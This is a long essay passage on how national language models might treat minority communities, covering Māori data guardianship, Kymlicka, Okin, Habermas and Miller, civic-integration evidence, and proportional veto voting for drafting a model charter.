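One of the clearest external protections in AI comes from New Zealand. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north, holds thousands of hours of recordings, many of them of elders. Transcribing these by hand was slow, so in 2018 it obtained funding to teach computers Māori. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days to read over 200,000 phrases aloud, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting speech recogniser is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

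Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of releasing the data for anyone to use. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) sets out the terms. The broadcaster is the data's guardian rather than its owner, any benefit goes back to the people the data came from, and Te Hiku decides on requests for access according to Māori custom. Te Hiku supports open-source technology in principle, but argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from it, so open release would mainly help outsiders.

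Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that other developers must sign a legally binding agreement before they can use Te Hiku's language tools through its online service. The agreement forbids purposes such as surveillance, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. However, New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, so the protection depends mainly on contract. A contract does little against a company that collects Māori recordings from elsewhere on the internet without signing one. The state has given the licence some support by making it the default for Māori cultural content produced with a government lab (Digital.govt.nz, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*).

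The licence mostly limits outsiders, so it is an external protection. But a Māori programmer who wants to publish an open model trained on Te Hiku's recordings also needs the guardians' permission. This is a mild restriction on a member, since she can still record her own voice or work with other speakers. It would be more serious if the guardians refused permission to people who criticised them.

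The developer of a national model faces a harder problem, because community control over data can conflict with making the model work equally well for everyone. If the hill community withholds its recordings, the model will be worse at understanding hill speech. At an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig warned against handing data to companies that do not care about the communities it comes from (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). A state can't assume that communities will trust it any more than they trust those companies. It could pay for access on the community's terms, or fund a community-run speech recogniser for the national model to use when someone speaks the hill language.

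### The three requests

The model tells the man from the hill community what the civil registry requires and how hill families usually regard marriages outside the community. It includes the views of hill people who have married out, whether or not the elders approve of them. If he fears that relatives will try to stop him, it explains his legal rights. It doesn't try to talk him into or out of the marriage.

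The teacher gets a lesson that gives the coastal community's memory of the founding the same standing as the majority's, instead of a paragraph at the end. Neither community can remove well-documented facts, and unlike the consociational lesson, this one doesn't need their approval. It can therefore mention coastal people who welcomed the new state and majority historians who regret how it came about.

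The daughter's request is the hard one because the coastal custom needs protection from the majority but also gives her less because she is a woman. The model should explain the custom, its usual defence, and the disagreement about it among coastal people. It should also tell her what the inheritance statute provides and where she can get confidential advice. If the law lets her choose between the custom and the statute, the custom is a default she can refuse. If the law makes the custom binding on her, it is an internal restriction, and the best a model can do is tell her so and explain how people go about changing it.

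But she asked whether the custom was *fair*. Under Kymlicka's principles it is not, because a rule giving a daughter half her brother's share fails to treat members of the community as equals. A consistent liberal multicultural model would tell her this, name the standard it is applying, and then set out how defenders of the custom reply. It would not decline to judge out of respect for the community, though a developer may be tempted to have it do so. Some coastal people would see its answer as the state lecturing them through a chatbot. The complaint has some force, since a state-sponsored model may have the same conversation with thousands of coastal women.

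### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

American courts faced a similar conflict over a membership rule of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico. The rule, dating from 1939, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the Pueblo's land and spoke its language, but they could not vote in Pueblo elections or inherit their mother's home, and they had no right to stay on the land after her death. Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give people equal protection of their laws.

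In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that Congress had not authorised such claims against a tribe in federal court, except to challenge detention. That left the dispute to the Pueblo's own institutions.

The rule helps a small community control who shares its land, but at the expense of women. Kymlicka considers this kind of sex discrimination unjust, but he is reluctant to let federal courts overturn a self-governing people's decisions, much as he would be reluctant to let one country's courts overrule another's. He thinks outsiders may criticise the rule and support members who want to change it, but should use force only against gross violations of human rights, such as slavery or mass expulsion. A model that tells a Pueblo woman about the arguments against the rule is not using force, so even this cautious position allows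 it to answer her.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought that Kymlicka had underestimated the problem. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that many cultures are largely concerned with controlling women, and that much of this control happens at home, where there is no formal rule for a liberal to reject. She thought group rights then strengthen the older men who usually speak for the group, and she wanted younger women included whenever groups negotiated their rights. Kymlicka accepted that the idea of an internal restriction had to cover private oppression too. Other critics, including the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, replied that Okin treated minority women as victims and overlooked their own efforts to reinterpret their traditions. For a developer, both points support asking coastal women, including young ones, to help write and test the answers on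 inheritance.

Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), rejected most group-specific rights. He thought equal treatment meant the same rules for everyone, and that a rule isn't unfair just because it is harder on people with certain beliefs. A law with a good enough justification should usually apply to everyone, and the state should repeal a law that lacks one instead of exempting one group. On this view, the Martinez children should have had the same protection from sex discrimination as other Americans, and the coastal daughter should get the same answer as any other daughter. But Barry accepted that a state has to choose a language, so his objection is much stronger against special treatment for coastal family custom than against the demand for a model that works in the coastal language.

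Chandran Kukathas criticised Kymlicka from the other side. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he based liberalism on toleration and freedom of association rather than personal autonomy. He argued that the state should leave groups alone, even illiberal ones, provided that members are free to leave, and that it should not give groups special rights or subsidies. He would leave the Pueblo to run its own affairs, and presumably would let each community build whatever model it could afford. The obvious difficulty is how much members may lose by leaving. Martinez would have had to give up her home and the community she had lived in all her life. Kukathas replied that someone can be free to leave even when leaving means losing a great deal. A model would still have a role under his approach, because the coastal daughter can't make much use of her freedom to leave if nobody tells her what would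 happen to her property.

Ayelet Shachar's proposal is the easiest to turn into instructions. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she argued that the state and the community should divide authority within each field, such as family law, and that members should be able to turn to the other authority at set points if the first one fails them. In the Pueblo's case, the community might decide who belongs, while the state protected the children's housing and inheritance. In the coastal case, religious authorities might govern the mourning rites and the family's duties to each other, while the statute governed shares of the estate unless every heir freely agreed otherwise. The model could then tell the daughter who decides what, and by what date she has to choose. Dividing a field is often difficult, because membership of a community can determine rights to its property, as it did for the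 Martinez children. A woman who takes the state's option may also lose her family's support, which no division of authority can prevent.

### Do models protect individual rights consistently?

All of this assumes that the model will uphold individual freedom when a community or a government asks it not to. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption, using 144 scenarios written by GPT-4.1 in which a government limits a right for the sake of some other goal. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each with a minor and a severe restriction in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. The researchers translated the scenarios into seven more languages and gave them to eleven models. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' answers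 from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Among individual articles, they most readily accepted limits on the rights to property, free movement and education. The result for property is discouraging for a daughter in an inheritance dispute. The models also accepted more restrictions after natural disasters than during civil unrest.

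Most models were also more willing to accept restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5, an old model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for a Qwen model, although machine translation makes the Zulu results less reliable. To a liberal multiculturalist, a model fluent in the coastal language still falls short of equal quality if it defends a woman's rights less firmly in that language than in the majority's.

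The researchers also changed the system prompt, telling the models in a single sentence to be staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average scores under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. The instruction was enough to reverse some models' stance on rights. Gemma 3 averaged 2.27 without a prompt but came close to 5 when told to defend the government, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction.

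These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring was also rough. Two people who checked 100 answers gave the same score only 56 per cent of the time, though they were within one point of each other 95 per cent of the time. A more important limitation here is that the scenarios always involved "the government" acting on "people", and never a minority's leaders who wanted to restrict one of its own members. A developer could adapt the test by replacing the government with a council of elders and running it in each community's language.

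### Can a model weaken a community from within?

Legal protections for minorities usually give them their own institutions, such as schools in their language. In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue that foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses, weaken these protections when the institutions use them. A minority school can choose its books, but if it uses a model to plan lessons, it brings the majority's assumptions into the classroom. Abiri and Towfigh think a religious school would get material that defaults to secular Western reasoning, even if the law carefully protected the school's independence.

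Abiri and Towfigh's argument has three stages. Models learn mainly from internet text, which dominant cultures produced. Training then compresses this text into billions of numbers, and nobody can trace a particular assumption back to its source or remove it. Alignment changes a model's output but not what it learned from the text, so the majority's way of thinking remains the default. They add that minorities cannot avoid this by building their own foundation models, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires more text than exists in most of their languages. They also cite a benchmark on which even the best models do much worse in African languages than in English. Their text and footnote give different figures for the gap, but both are above 20 percentage points.

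The evidence on the third stage is mixed. Reward models inherit values from their base models, which supports it. But example answers quickly changed models' stances in Bhatia and colleagues' tests, so Abiri and Towfigh's word "irreversible" seems too strong, even if a stance on immigration is narrower than a way of reasoning. Te Hiku's speech recogniser also shows that a small community can build some of its own AI, although building a recogniser takes far less text and money than training a general model.

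Abiri and Towfigh want the law to govern how developers build models and point to several methods that could help. One connects a base model to smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of a particular community. Another has reviewers from each community check training data written for its language. A state that trains its own model from scratch can adopt such methods at every stage without waiting for a new law. A state that adapts a foreign model can use them only after pretraining, the stage where Abiri and Towfigh think the problem begins.

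## Civic integration: one public culture for all citizens

Under consociationalism and liberal multiculturalism, what a state owes people depends partly on their community. Civic integrationists want the state to treat everyone simply as a citizen, and to leave religion and family life to the people concerned.

Supporters of civic integration disagree about how much the shared public culture should contain. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would limit it to the constitution and the country's habits of political argument. The British theorist David Miller would add a national identity with a shared history and symbols. Since the late 1990s, many European governments have taken a different approach, requiring immigrants to learn the language and take classes about the country.

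### Constitutional patriotism

Habermas, in *Multiculturalism* (1994), argues roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a modern society will not agree on how to live. They can agree on how to make laws and how to keep power in check.
2. The state should therefore keep two things apart: the political culture that all citizens share, and the ways of life of the communities they belong to.
3. If the state merges them, the majority ends up using public power to favour its own way of life, and other citizens lose their equal rights.
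4. So the state may ask newcomers to accept the constitution's principles, as the country's political culture interprets them. It may not ask them to adopt the majority's customs, as Prussia did when it tried to make Polish immigrants German.
5. A constitution also needs citizens who care about it. They come to care by arguing over what its principles mean in the light of their own country's history. Habermas calls this loyalty constitutional patriotism.

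He thinks every legal system carries traces of the people who made it, such as Germany's special guarantees for Christian churches, so he doesn't claim that a political culture can be neutral. He also accepts that immigrants who become citizens will gradually change how the country reads its constitution. He would exclude only fundamentalist groups that leave no room for reasonable disagreement.

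Habermas also objects to protecting cultures the way conservationists protect species. He argues that a culture survives because each new generation is persuaded to keep it, and that a state could guarantee its survival only by taking away its members' freedom to reject it. This objection would apply to a charter chapter meant to keep coastal inheritance custom alive. But he allows subsidies and self-administration where people need them to enjoy equal rights, so in practice he is closer to Kymlicka than the label "constitutional patriotism" suggests.

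### Liberal nationality

*Nationality and Cultural Pluralism* (Miller, 1995) argues that citizens need a shared national identity in addition to shared principles. Minorities can rarely force a majority to do anything, so they depend on its sense of fairness. People will support another group's just demands if they trust that group to support theirs later. Miller thinks this trust comes from seeing each other as members of one nation, which needs a common history as well as common values. He concludes that the state should pass on this identity, mainly through schools that mix children from different communities and teach them a common core.

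The danger is that the national identity comes from the dominant ethnic group, and Miller agrees that it usually does. He wants to keep it open to revision through a continuing conversation about what the nation is, in which traditionalists have no special authority. The majority has to give up elements of the identity that another group finds repugnant, and minorities have to give up values that conflict with an inclusive nationality. Miller rejects the conservative view that a state should shield national myths from criticism.

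He opposes most special rights for ethnic groups because he fears they would harden divisions. However, he makes an exception for groups with their own sense of nationhood, and the coastal community, which remembers governing itself, may well be one. His case for a common identity is therefore weaker on the coast than it would be for a scattered minority.

### Courses, tests and contracts

European civic-integration policies make legal statuses such as permanent residence or citizenship depend on language skills and knowledge of the country. Goodman's *Immigration and Membership Politics in Western Europe* (2014) describes their tests, courses and contracts as gatekeepers between outsiders and insiders. The Netherlands introduced a 12-month course in 1998, and at least 16 European countries now use integration contracts or something similar.

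The French contract is a fairly light example. From 2003, new immigrants from outside the EU signed an agreement with the state and attended one day of civics. Those with poor French could also get up to 400 hours of language classes. The contract reached different parts of France in different years between 2003 and 2006, so in *“Welcome to France”*, Emeriau, Hainmueller and colleagues (2025) compared immigrants who arrived just before it reached their area with those who arrived just after. They used census records on more than a million people, a labour survey and their own survey of refugees.

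One year after arrival, immigrants in the later group were 5.5 percentage points more likely to have a job, against a baseline of about 27 per cent. The difference fell to 3.7 points after two years and then nearly disappeared. In the refugee survey, the researchers found no clear effect on how connected people felt to France or how often they felt like outsiders. With only 955 usable responses, the survey may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. It also measured attachment to France, not trust or agreement with the values taught in class. One day of civics is also a weak test of civic integration.

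Norway's programme is a better test of civic integration because it requires refugees to complete two years of full-time coursework. It also started at different times in different places, so whether a refugee had to attend was partly luck. In *Do Integration Courses Influence Refugees' Integration Trajectories?*, Ferwerda and Finseraas (2025) followed refugees for up to 15 years. The programme helped them economically in the short term but had little or no effect on whether they became citizens, voted, married outside their group or lived in less segregated areas. It also hardly changed their political and social attitudes.

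Comparisons between countries give similar results on values and trust. *Civic integration policy?* (Brinkmeyer 2022), a thesis that used eight rounds of the European Social Survey in 15 countries, found that the programmes made immigrants more satisfied with their lives but did not change their attitudes or sense of belonging. *Does Mandatory Integration Matter?* (Goodman and Wright 2015) found that immigrants were more interested in politics in countries with stricter requirements, but found no effect on social trust.

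This evidence concerns recent immigrants, and a community that has lived in the country for centuries might react differently. Still, these studies give a government little reason to expect that its model will bring communities' values together by teaching common principles. The government would do better to defend a common charter as a fair way of treating citizens who will go on disagreeing. Emeriau and colleagues saw no backlash, so there is also little support for the fear that civics lessons drive people away. Giving immigrants citizenship sooner may work better than civics lessons. *Citizenship and Integration* (2022), a survey of the research, concludes that faster access to citizenship improves immigrants' economic, political and social integration.

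### A common language at the least cost

A common language is usually the majority's language, which makes it awkward for anyone who wants the state to favour no culture. Stilz argues in *Civic Nationalism and Language Policy* that a civic nation can still justify having one. Her two main reasons are that people who don't speak a widely used language are shut out of many jobs, and that citizens who can't follow a common debate have to leave politics to an elite. Neither reason depends on one language being better than another.

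Brian Barry thought such reasons justified promoting the majority's language alone. Stilz thinks they justify less, and uses the example of a school with Jewish, Sikh and Christian pupils. To improve discipline, the principal introduces a uniform that includes a cap, so pupils can no longer wear yarmulkes or turbans. If a uniform without a cap would work equally well, the Jewish and Sikh pupils have a fair complaint. To them, the principal looks just like one who wanted to alienate them. A state that refuses all support for minority languages puts their speakers in the same position. A state should therefore promote its common language in the way that least burdens people who care about other languages, usually by supporting those languages too.

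Barry objected to compulsory Welsh lessons partly because pupils could spend the time learning something more useful. Stilz also counters that, by the same reasoning, Iceland should gradually replace Icelandic with English.

The least-cost rule would count against making a national model reply only in the majority's language when it could also reply in the coastal one. The model could answer in the coastal language and add the official terms that the user will meet on forms and in court. Stilz's view also changes the order in which a developer should add languages. She thinks a large enough group of speakers has a claim to public support, but that having been there first does not by itself justify special treatment. A large immigrant language could therefore come before the hill language, the reverse of what Kymlicka's view suggests.

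### One charter and the same answer for everyone

The starting point that Habermas and Miller share translates into fairly simple instructions for a national model, although neither was writing about language models. The developer would write one charter, based on the constitution and civil law, with no separate chapters for communities. The model would describe each community's beliefs accurately and say whose they are, without endorsing or attacking them. It would never guess a user's community and change its advice to match.

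A developer can check that last rule more easily than most other rules, by sending the model the same request under a hill name, a coastal name and a majority name and comparing the answers. The rule has a limit in countries like India, where different family laws apply to different religions and the model has to ask which law applies to the user. A civic integrationist would want parliament to pass a single code, but until it did, a model that gave everyone the same legal answer would mislead people.

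The developer would still need human judges from every community, but it might ask them to choose the answer they could defend to a citizen from another community rather than the one they like best. Miller similarly thinks that minority politicians should argue from principles that other groups can share. He accepts reserved seats for minorities only as a second-best solution, when their voices would otherwise go unheard. With a majority of 70 per cent, a panel of judges probably needs such reserved seats.

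### The three requests

The man from the hill community gets the same answer as the woman would if she wrote in about him. The model explains what the civil registry requires and that the law leaves the decision to the couple. It describes what each community's religion teaches about mixed marriage, and helps him think about what he wants. This is better than the consociational answer, which has no principle for couples from two communities. But if the model nudged him towards the wedding for the sake of national unity, it would interfere in a part of life that civic integration is meant to leave alone. A developer might be tempted to have the model encourage mixed marriages because governments and researchers often treat them as a sign of integration. Emeriau and colleagues, for example, counted having a French-born partner as one of their main measures.

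The daughter learns what share the statute gives her and how to claim it. On fairness, the model answers that she and her brother are equal citizens, so no court should give him more because he is a man. If every heir freely agrees to follow the custom, the model treats that as a private matter and describes the arguments on both sides. She may find this evasive, because she asked about her family, not the courts. A liberal multicultural model would answer that the custom is unfair. If the statute itself gives her half her brother's share, the civic model has to answer that the law conflicts with the country's own principle of equality, even though the government that paid for the model may object.

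Habermas and Miller disagree about the history request. In a lesson based on constitutional patriotism, pupils would judge the founding by the constitution's principles. They would ask what rights the new state created, who did not get them, and whether the state could justify ending coastal self-rule. Habermas's example of this kind of argument is the dispute among West German scholars in 1986 and 1987 over the place of Nazi crimes in their country's history. Pupils don't have to feel proud of the founding, or agree about it, as long as they argue from the same principles.

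Miller wants the pupils to learn a shared story, though each community may tell it with different emphases. The majority would probably have to give up the title "liberation", since coastal people find it offensive. In return, the coastal community would have to give up any version in which the state is merely an occupier. Miller would also let teachers adapt the common core to their pupils' backgrounds, so a coastal school and a majority school could get somewhat different lessons, which loosens the rule about giving everyone the same answer.

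Habermas's lesson requires less of the coastal pupils, who can accept the constitution and still mourn what their community lost. Miller's lesson includes them in the national story, but only if the majority actually gives up part of its own version.

### Whose culture is it?

The shared public culture is often just the majority's culture. Kymlicka's argument that no state is neutral supports this view, and the French contract is an example. Its planners designed the civics day as a general introduction to French institutions. But according to Emeriau and colleagues, gender equality and *laïcité*, the French form of secularism, came to dominate it, and the slides added *laïcité* to the national motto of liberty, equality and fraternity. Joppke, in *France*, considers the policy more a continuation of the country's old assimilationist approach than a new one.

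A public culture based only on political principles can still exclude people. Mueller (2006) reports the criticism that political values can do so as effectively as ethnic ties. Civic integration tests can also serve different purposes. Goodman (2019) notes that former Soviet states introduced tests much like Western Europe's soon after independence, but used them to distinguish native residents from Russian ones and to rebuild the national language.

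Both philosophers reply that the culture can change. Miller points to Australia, where he thinks many different groups helped to replace the old "White Australian" identity, and Habermas expects new citizens to change how a country understands its principles. This reply works better for a parliament than for a model, because a model learns what counts as a normal family or a normal week from text that the majority mostly wrote, and public debate doesn't change the model once it is trained. A developer would have to reopen the charter on a fixed schedule and retrain the model. At each revision, the developer could use Stilz's uniform test to check whether another wording would serve the same purpose while burdening minorities less.

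### Equality is not specific enough

Principles that everyone accepts, whether in constitutions or in national creeds such as Malaysia's Rukun Negara, tend to be too general to settle cases. Miller himself calls equality a slippery notion. A ban on Sunday trading applies to everyone, but it treats Jews and Christians unequally. A defender of coastal custom could say that giving the brother a larger share is equal treatment because he has a duty to support the family.

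If the charter contains only the word "equality", the judges have to decide what it means. The majority's reading would then dominate training, as its preferences did in the earlier example with 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The result might even be worse for the minorities, because the model would present one community's reading as the meaning of the constitution.

Habermas replies that citizens only need to agree on the procedure for settling such disputes. A developer could attach laws and court rulings to each principle and have the model explain that a question is still open where there are none. But procedures produce compromises, as when British MPs voted in the 1990s on lowering the age of consent for gay men from 21. Campaigners argued that equality required 16, the age for heterosexuals, but the Commons chose 18. A model that defined equality by the latest vote would have had to defend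 18 as equal treatment, so a model needs to separate what the law is from whether the law lives up to the principle.

### Countries with more than one nation

Stepan (2008), in *Comparative Theory and Political Practice*, argues that building a single public culture suits some countries and not others. Building a nation-state and building a democracy can reinforce each other when only one important group sees itself as a nation. They conflict when several groups do, as in India at independence or Spain at Franco's death, because the state favors one nation's culture and pushes the others aside.

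Stepan, Juan Linz and Yogendra Yadav propose a "state-nation" for such countries. It recognises several cultures, often with several official languages, but keeps some common symbols and institutions. It is usually a federation in which some regions have powers that others lack. Individual rights are the same everywhere, and the central government has to protect them. They hope people will be loyal to both their region and the country.

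To test the claim that only nation-states produce enough trust, Stepan ranked 11 long-standing federal democracies from 1 (most trust) to 11 (least) by how much their citizens trusted six institutions, including the legislature, the courts and the police. The five countries closest to a state-nation had an average rank of 4.8, and the six closest to a nation-state had an average rank of 7.0. About the same share of people in each group expressed strong pride in their country (84 and 83 per cent). In India, Muslims were about as likely as other citizens to be proud of being Indian.

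These figures can't show that recognising several cultures creates trust. The surveys date from the 1990s, Brazil and Austria did better than Belgium and Spain, and without Argentina the nation-state average improves to 6.2. But the figures are evidence against the claim that a country needs a single national culture to have trusted institutions. They count less against Miller's view, since he also wants people to combine a group identity with a national one.

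If coastal people in the hypothetical country still think of themselves as a nation, a developer who followed Stepan would keep one charter for rights and civil law, give the coastal language official standing in the model, and let the coast's elected government commission history material for its own schools. The hill community might not want that power and would not have to take it. The daughter would still get the same answers from the model about her rights, because Stepan leaves rights to the central government.

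## Voting rules that protect minorities

Whichever approach a country takes, somebody has to settle the wording of the charter. A drafting body with members from all three communities will produce rival drafts, and an ordinary vote gives the majority every clause it wants. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin devised a voting rule for ordinary lists of options that gives each minority a limited number of vetoes. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, adapt the rule to texts written by an AI model. They propose it to repair a system called the Habermas machine.

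### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas machine to write statements that people with different opinions can all accept. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the machine keeps the winner of this simulated election.
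4. The machine repeats this until it has four statements, which the members rank themselves.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, the model drafts revisions, and they vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's simulated election contributed most to this success, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the machine.

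Both the simulated and the real vote use the Schulze method, under which an option that beats every rival head to head always wins. If 51 per cent of a group put the same statement first, it wins, however much the other 49 per cent dislike it. In practice, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. Chooi and colleagues reply that this is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing to any particular minority. The coastal community has good reason to want a guarantee, because it would have to live with a charter for years. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system in which AI agents write and rank statements for their users, still uses the Schulze method.

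### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

Under Moulin's rule, *n* voters rank *m* options, and a coalition of *k* voters can veto

$$\left\lceil \frac{mk}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. To use these vetoes, the members have to agree. A coalition with *v* vetoes blocks an option only if all its members prefer the same *m* − *v* other options to it. Roughly, 30 per cent of voters can block anything that they all rank below the same 70 per cent of the options. The options that nobody blocks make up the *proportional veto core*.

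Suppose a panel of 20 people has to choose among ten drafts of a charter clause on inheritance questions like the daughter's. Twelve members come from the majority, five from the coast and three from the hills, which gives the minorities slightly more seats than their share of the population. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a bloc gives any given draft the same score out of 100, but members differ in the minimum score at which they agree to a draft.

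| Draft clause: the model should... | Majority's score | Coast's score | Hill's score | Members who agree (majority, coast, hill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. say that only equal shares are fair | 100 | 0 | 40 | 12, 0, 1 |
| B. recommend equal shares and call other customs outdated | 85 | 10 | 35 | 12, 0, 1 |
| C. say that a judge, not the family, should divide the estate | 75 | 40 | 5 | 12, 2, 0 |
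| D. explain the statute, then each custom and the objections to it | 70 | 45 | 45 | 12, 3, 2 |
| E. be fair to everyone and respect tradition | 65 | 50 | 50 | 12, 5, 3 |
| F. explain each custom without criticism | 55 | 75 | 70 | 5, 5, 3 |
| G. defend the brother's larger share | 10 | 100 | 30 | 0, 5, 0 |
| H. refer coastal users to their clergy | 5 | 85 | 20 | 0, 5, 0 |
| I. decline to discuss inheritance | 30 | 30 | 25 | 1, 1, 0 |
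| J. leave the division to each family | 40 | 60 | 100 | 2, 5, 3 |

The majority has ⌈10 × 12/20⌉ − 1 = 5 vetoes, the coast has ⌈2.5⌉ − 1 = 2, and the hill bloc has ⌈1.5⌉ − 1 = 1. The majority vetoes F, G, H, I and J, the coast vetoes A and B, and the hill bloc vetoes C.

That leaves D and E. Blocs can also combine their votes, but no alliance can remove either draft. For instance, the majority and the coast together have eight vetoes, enough to block D if both preferred the same two drafts to it, but they don't both prefer any draft to D.

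Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among the surviving options by Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. D beats E by 110 points to 106. Under the Schulze method, the panel would have adopted A, because 12 of the 20 members ranked it first.

### The same panel under three other rules

A developer could instead choose the draft with the highest mean score. A wins again, with 66, even though the coast gives it zero.

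Standard preference training also averages people's judgments. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model must misrepresent a group whose preferences are distinctive, and that the guaranteed error is larger for smaller groups. In one of their tests, most judges wanted positive text about films and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote positively and ignored conciseness.

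Their alternative sorts the judges into groups by their preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. On the panel, this rule picks F because its lowest score from any bloc, 55, is higher than any other draft's. But all 12 majority members prefer the same five drafts to F, and seven of those members don't agree to F at all. The rule ignores the size of the blocs, so a bloc of three counts as much as a bloc of twelve. Small groups may still do badly in real training, because there is less data about what they want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method served a minority worse as the minority's share of the data fell.

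Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements, instead multiplies the groups' agreement rates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. Polis estimates each group's rate as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), which pulls small samples towards one half. The product for E is 13/14 × 6/7 × 4/5, or 0.64, twice that of any other draft.

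| Draft | Mean score | Lowest bloc score | Polis product | Moulin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **66** | 0 | 0.05 | coast blocks |
| B | 59 | 10 | 0.05 | coast blocks |
| C | 56 | 5 | 0.08 | hill blocks |
| D | 60 | 45 | 0.32 | **survives** |
| E | 59 | 50 | **0.64** | **survives** |
| F | 62 | **55** | 0.29 | majority blocks |
| G | 36 | 10 | 0.01 | majority blocks |
| H | 27 | 5 | 0.01 | majority blocks |
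| I | 29 | 25 | 0.01 | majority blocks |
| J | 54 | 40 | 0.15 | majority blocks |

If the Borda count decides among the clauses that survive each rule, the four rules pick four different clauses. The model would tell a coastal daughter that her custom is unfair under clause A, but would not criticize it under clause F.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the Polis formula to write a charter in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements. They then selected the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own charter. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The model trained on the new charter showed less social bias than one trained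 on Anthropic's charter and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this "a kind of rule by the majority". That seems too harsh, since strong opposition from one group can block a statement. But the formula protects only the groups that Polis finds by clustering people's votes, and here Polis found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The survey company couldn't track race, so the researchers couldn't check whether a racial minority opposed the statements they adopted.

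The way the software draws the groups can change the result. The hill members like draft C least and draft J best. If the software put the coast and the hill bloc into one group of eight, C would rise from 0.08 to 0.28 and overtake J, which would be at 0.19.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, make the same criticism of Polis and of Remesh, a similar platform that uses the lowest group's agreement rate instead of the product. To score a statement, they propose using each other statement to split people into those who agreed with that other statement and those who didn't. Their measure checks how well the scored statement does on both sides of each split and averages the results.

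### When a model can write endless drafts

A panel can rank ten drafts, but a language model can write any number. The survivors among 16 drafts might be options that a minority would have blocked if it had seen a thousand. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure vetoes against everything the model might write. A coalition *T* blocks a draft if its members all prefer a set of drafts *S* with

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

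where $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the model's next draft belongs to *S*. The small allowance $\epsilon$ makes blocking slightly harder. Without it there might be no survivor, because with unlimited drafts there could always be another one that everybody prefers.

To find a survivor, the algorithm collects a large batch of drafts. It then picks a person at random, asks which remaining draft they like least, and deletes it. It repeats this until only one draft is left. The number of drafts it needs depends on $\epsilon$ and on how sure the developer wants to be, but not on the size of the population, so a country of 80 million needs no more drafts than a town does.

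The number can still be large. For an allowance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many questions. They also proved that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer in the worst case. Nobody can pick a least favourite from thousands of texts, so in practice a reward model would probably have to predict people's answers, as it does in the Habermas machine. The essay on that machine warns that such predictions may be less accurate for people who normally use another language, who in this country would include many hill villagers.

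How well a voting rule protects minorities also depends on the source of the drafts. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries for every insult to a minority. If the voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks it, whereas their rule lets even a small minority block it. But if 40 per cent of the drafts were versions of "only equal shares are fair", the coast, with only a quarter of the panel, could not block them all. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source broadly acceptable, and suggest, as one option, writing each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter.

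### Tests on simulated voters

The researchers used this option in their experiments. For each of six American political topics, they had GPT-5 mini write one statement for each of 100 invented personas, then rank all 100 statements as each persona would. They applied each voting rule to only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, then evaluated the chosen statement against the full set. They measured the smallest $\epsilon$ at which no veto blocks the statement, so zero is the best score.

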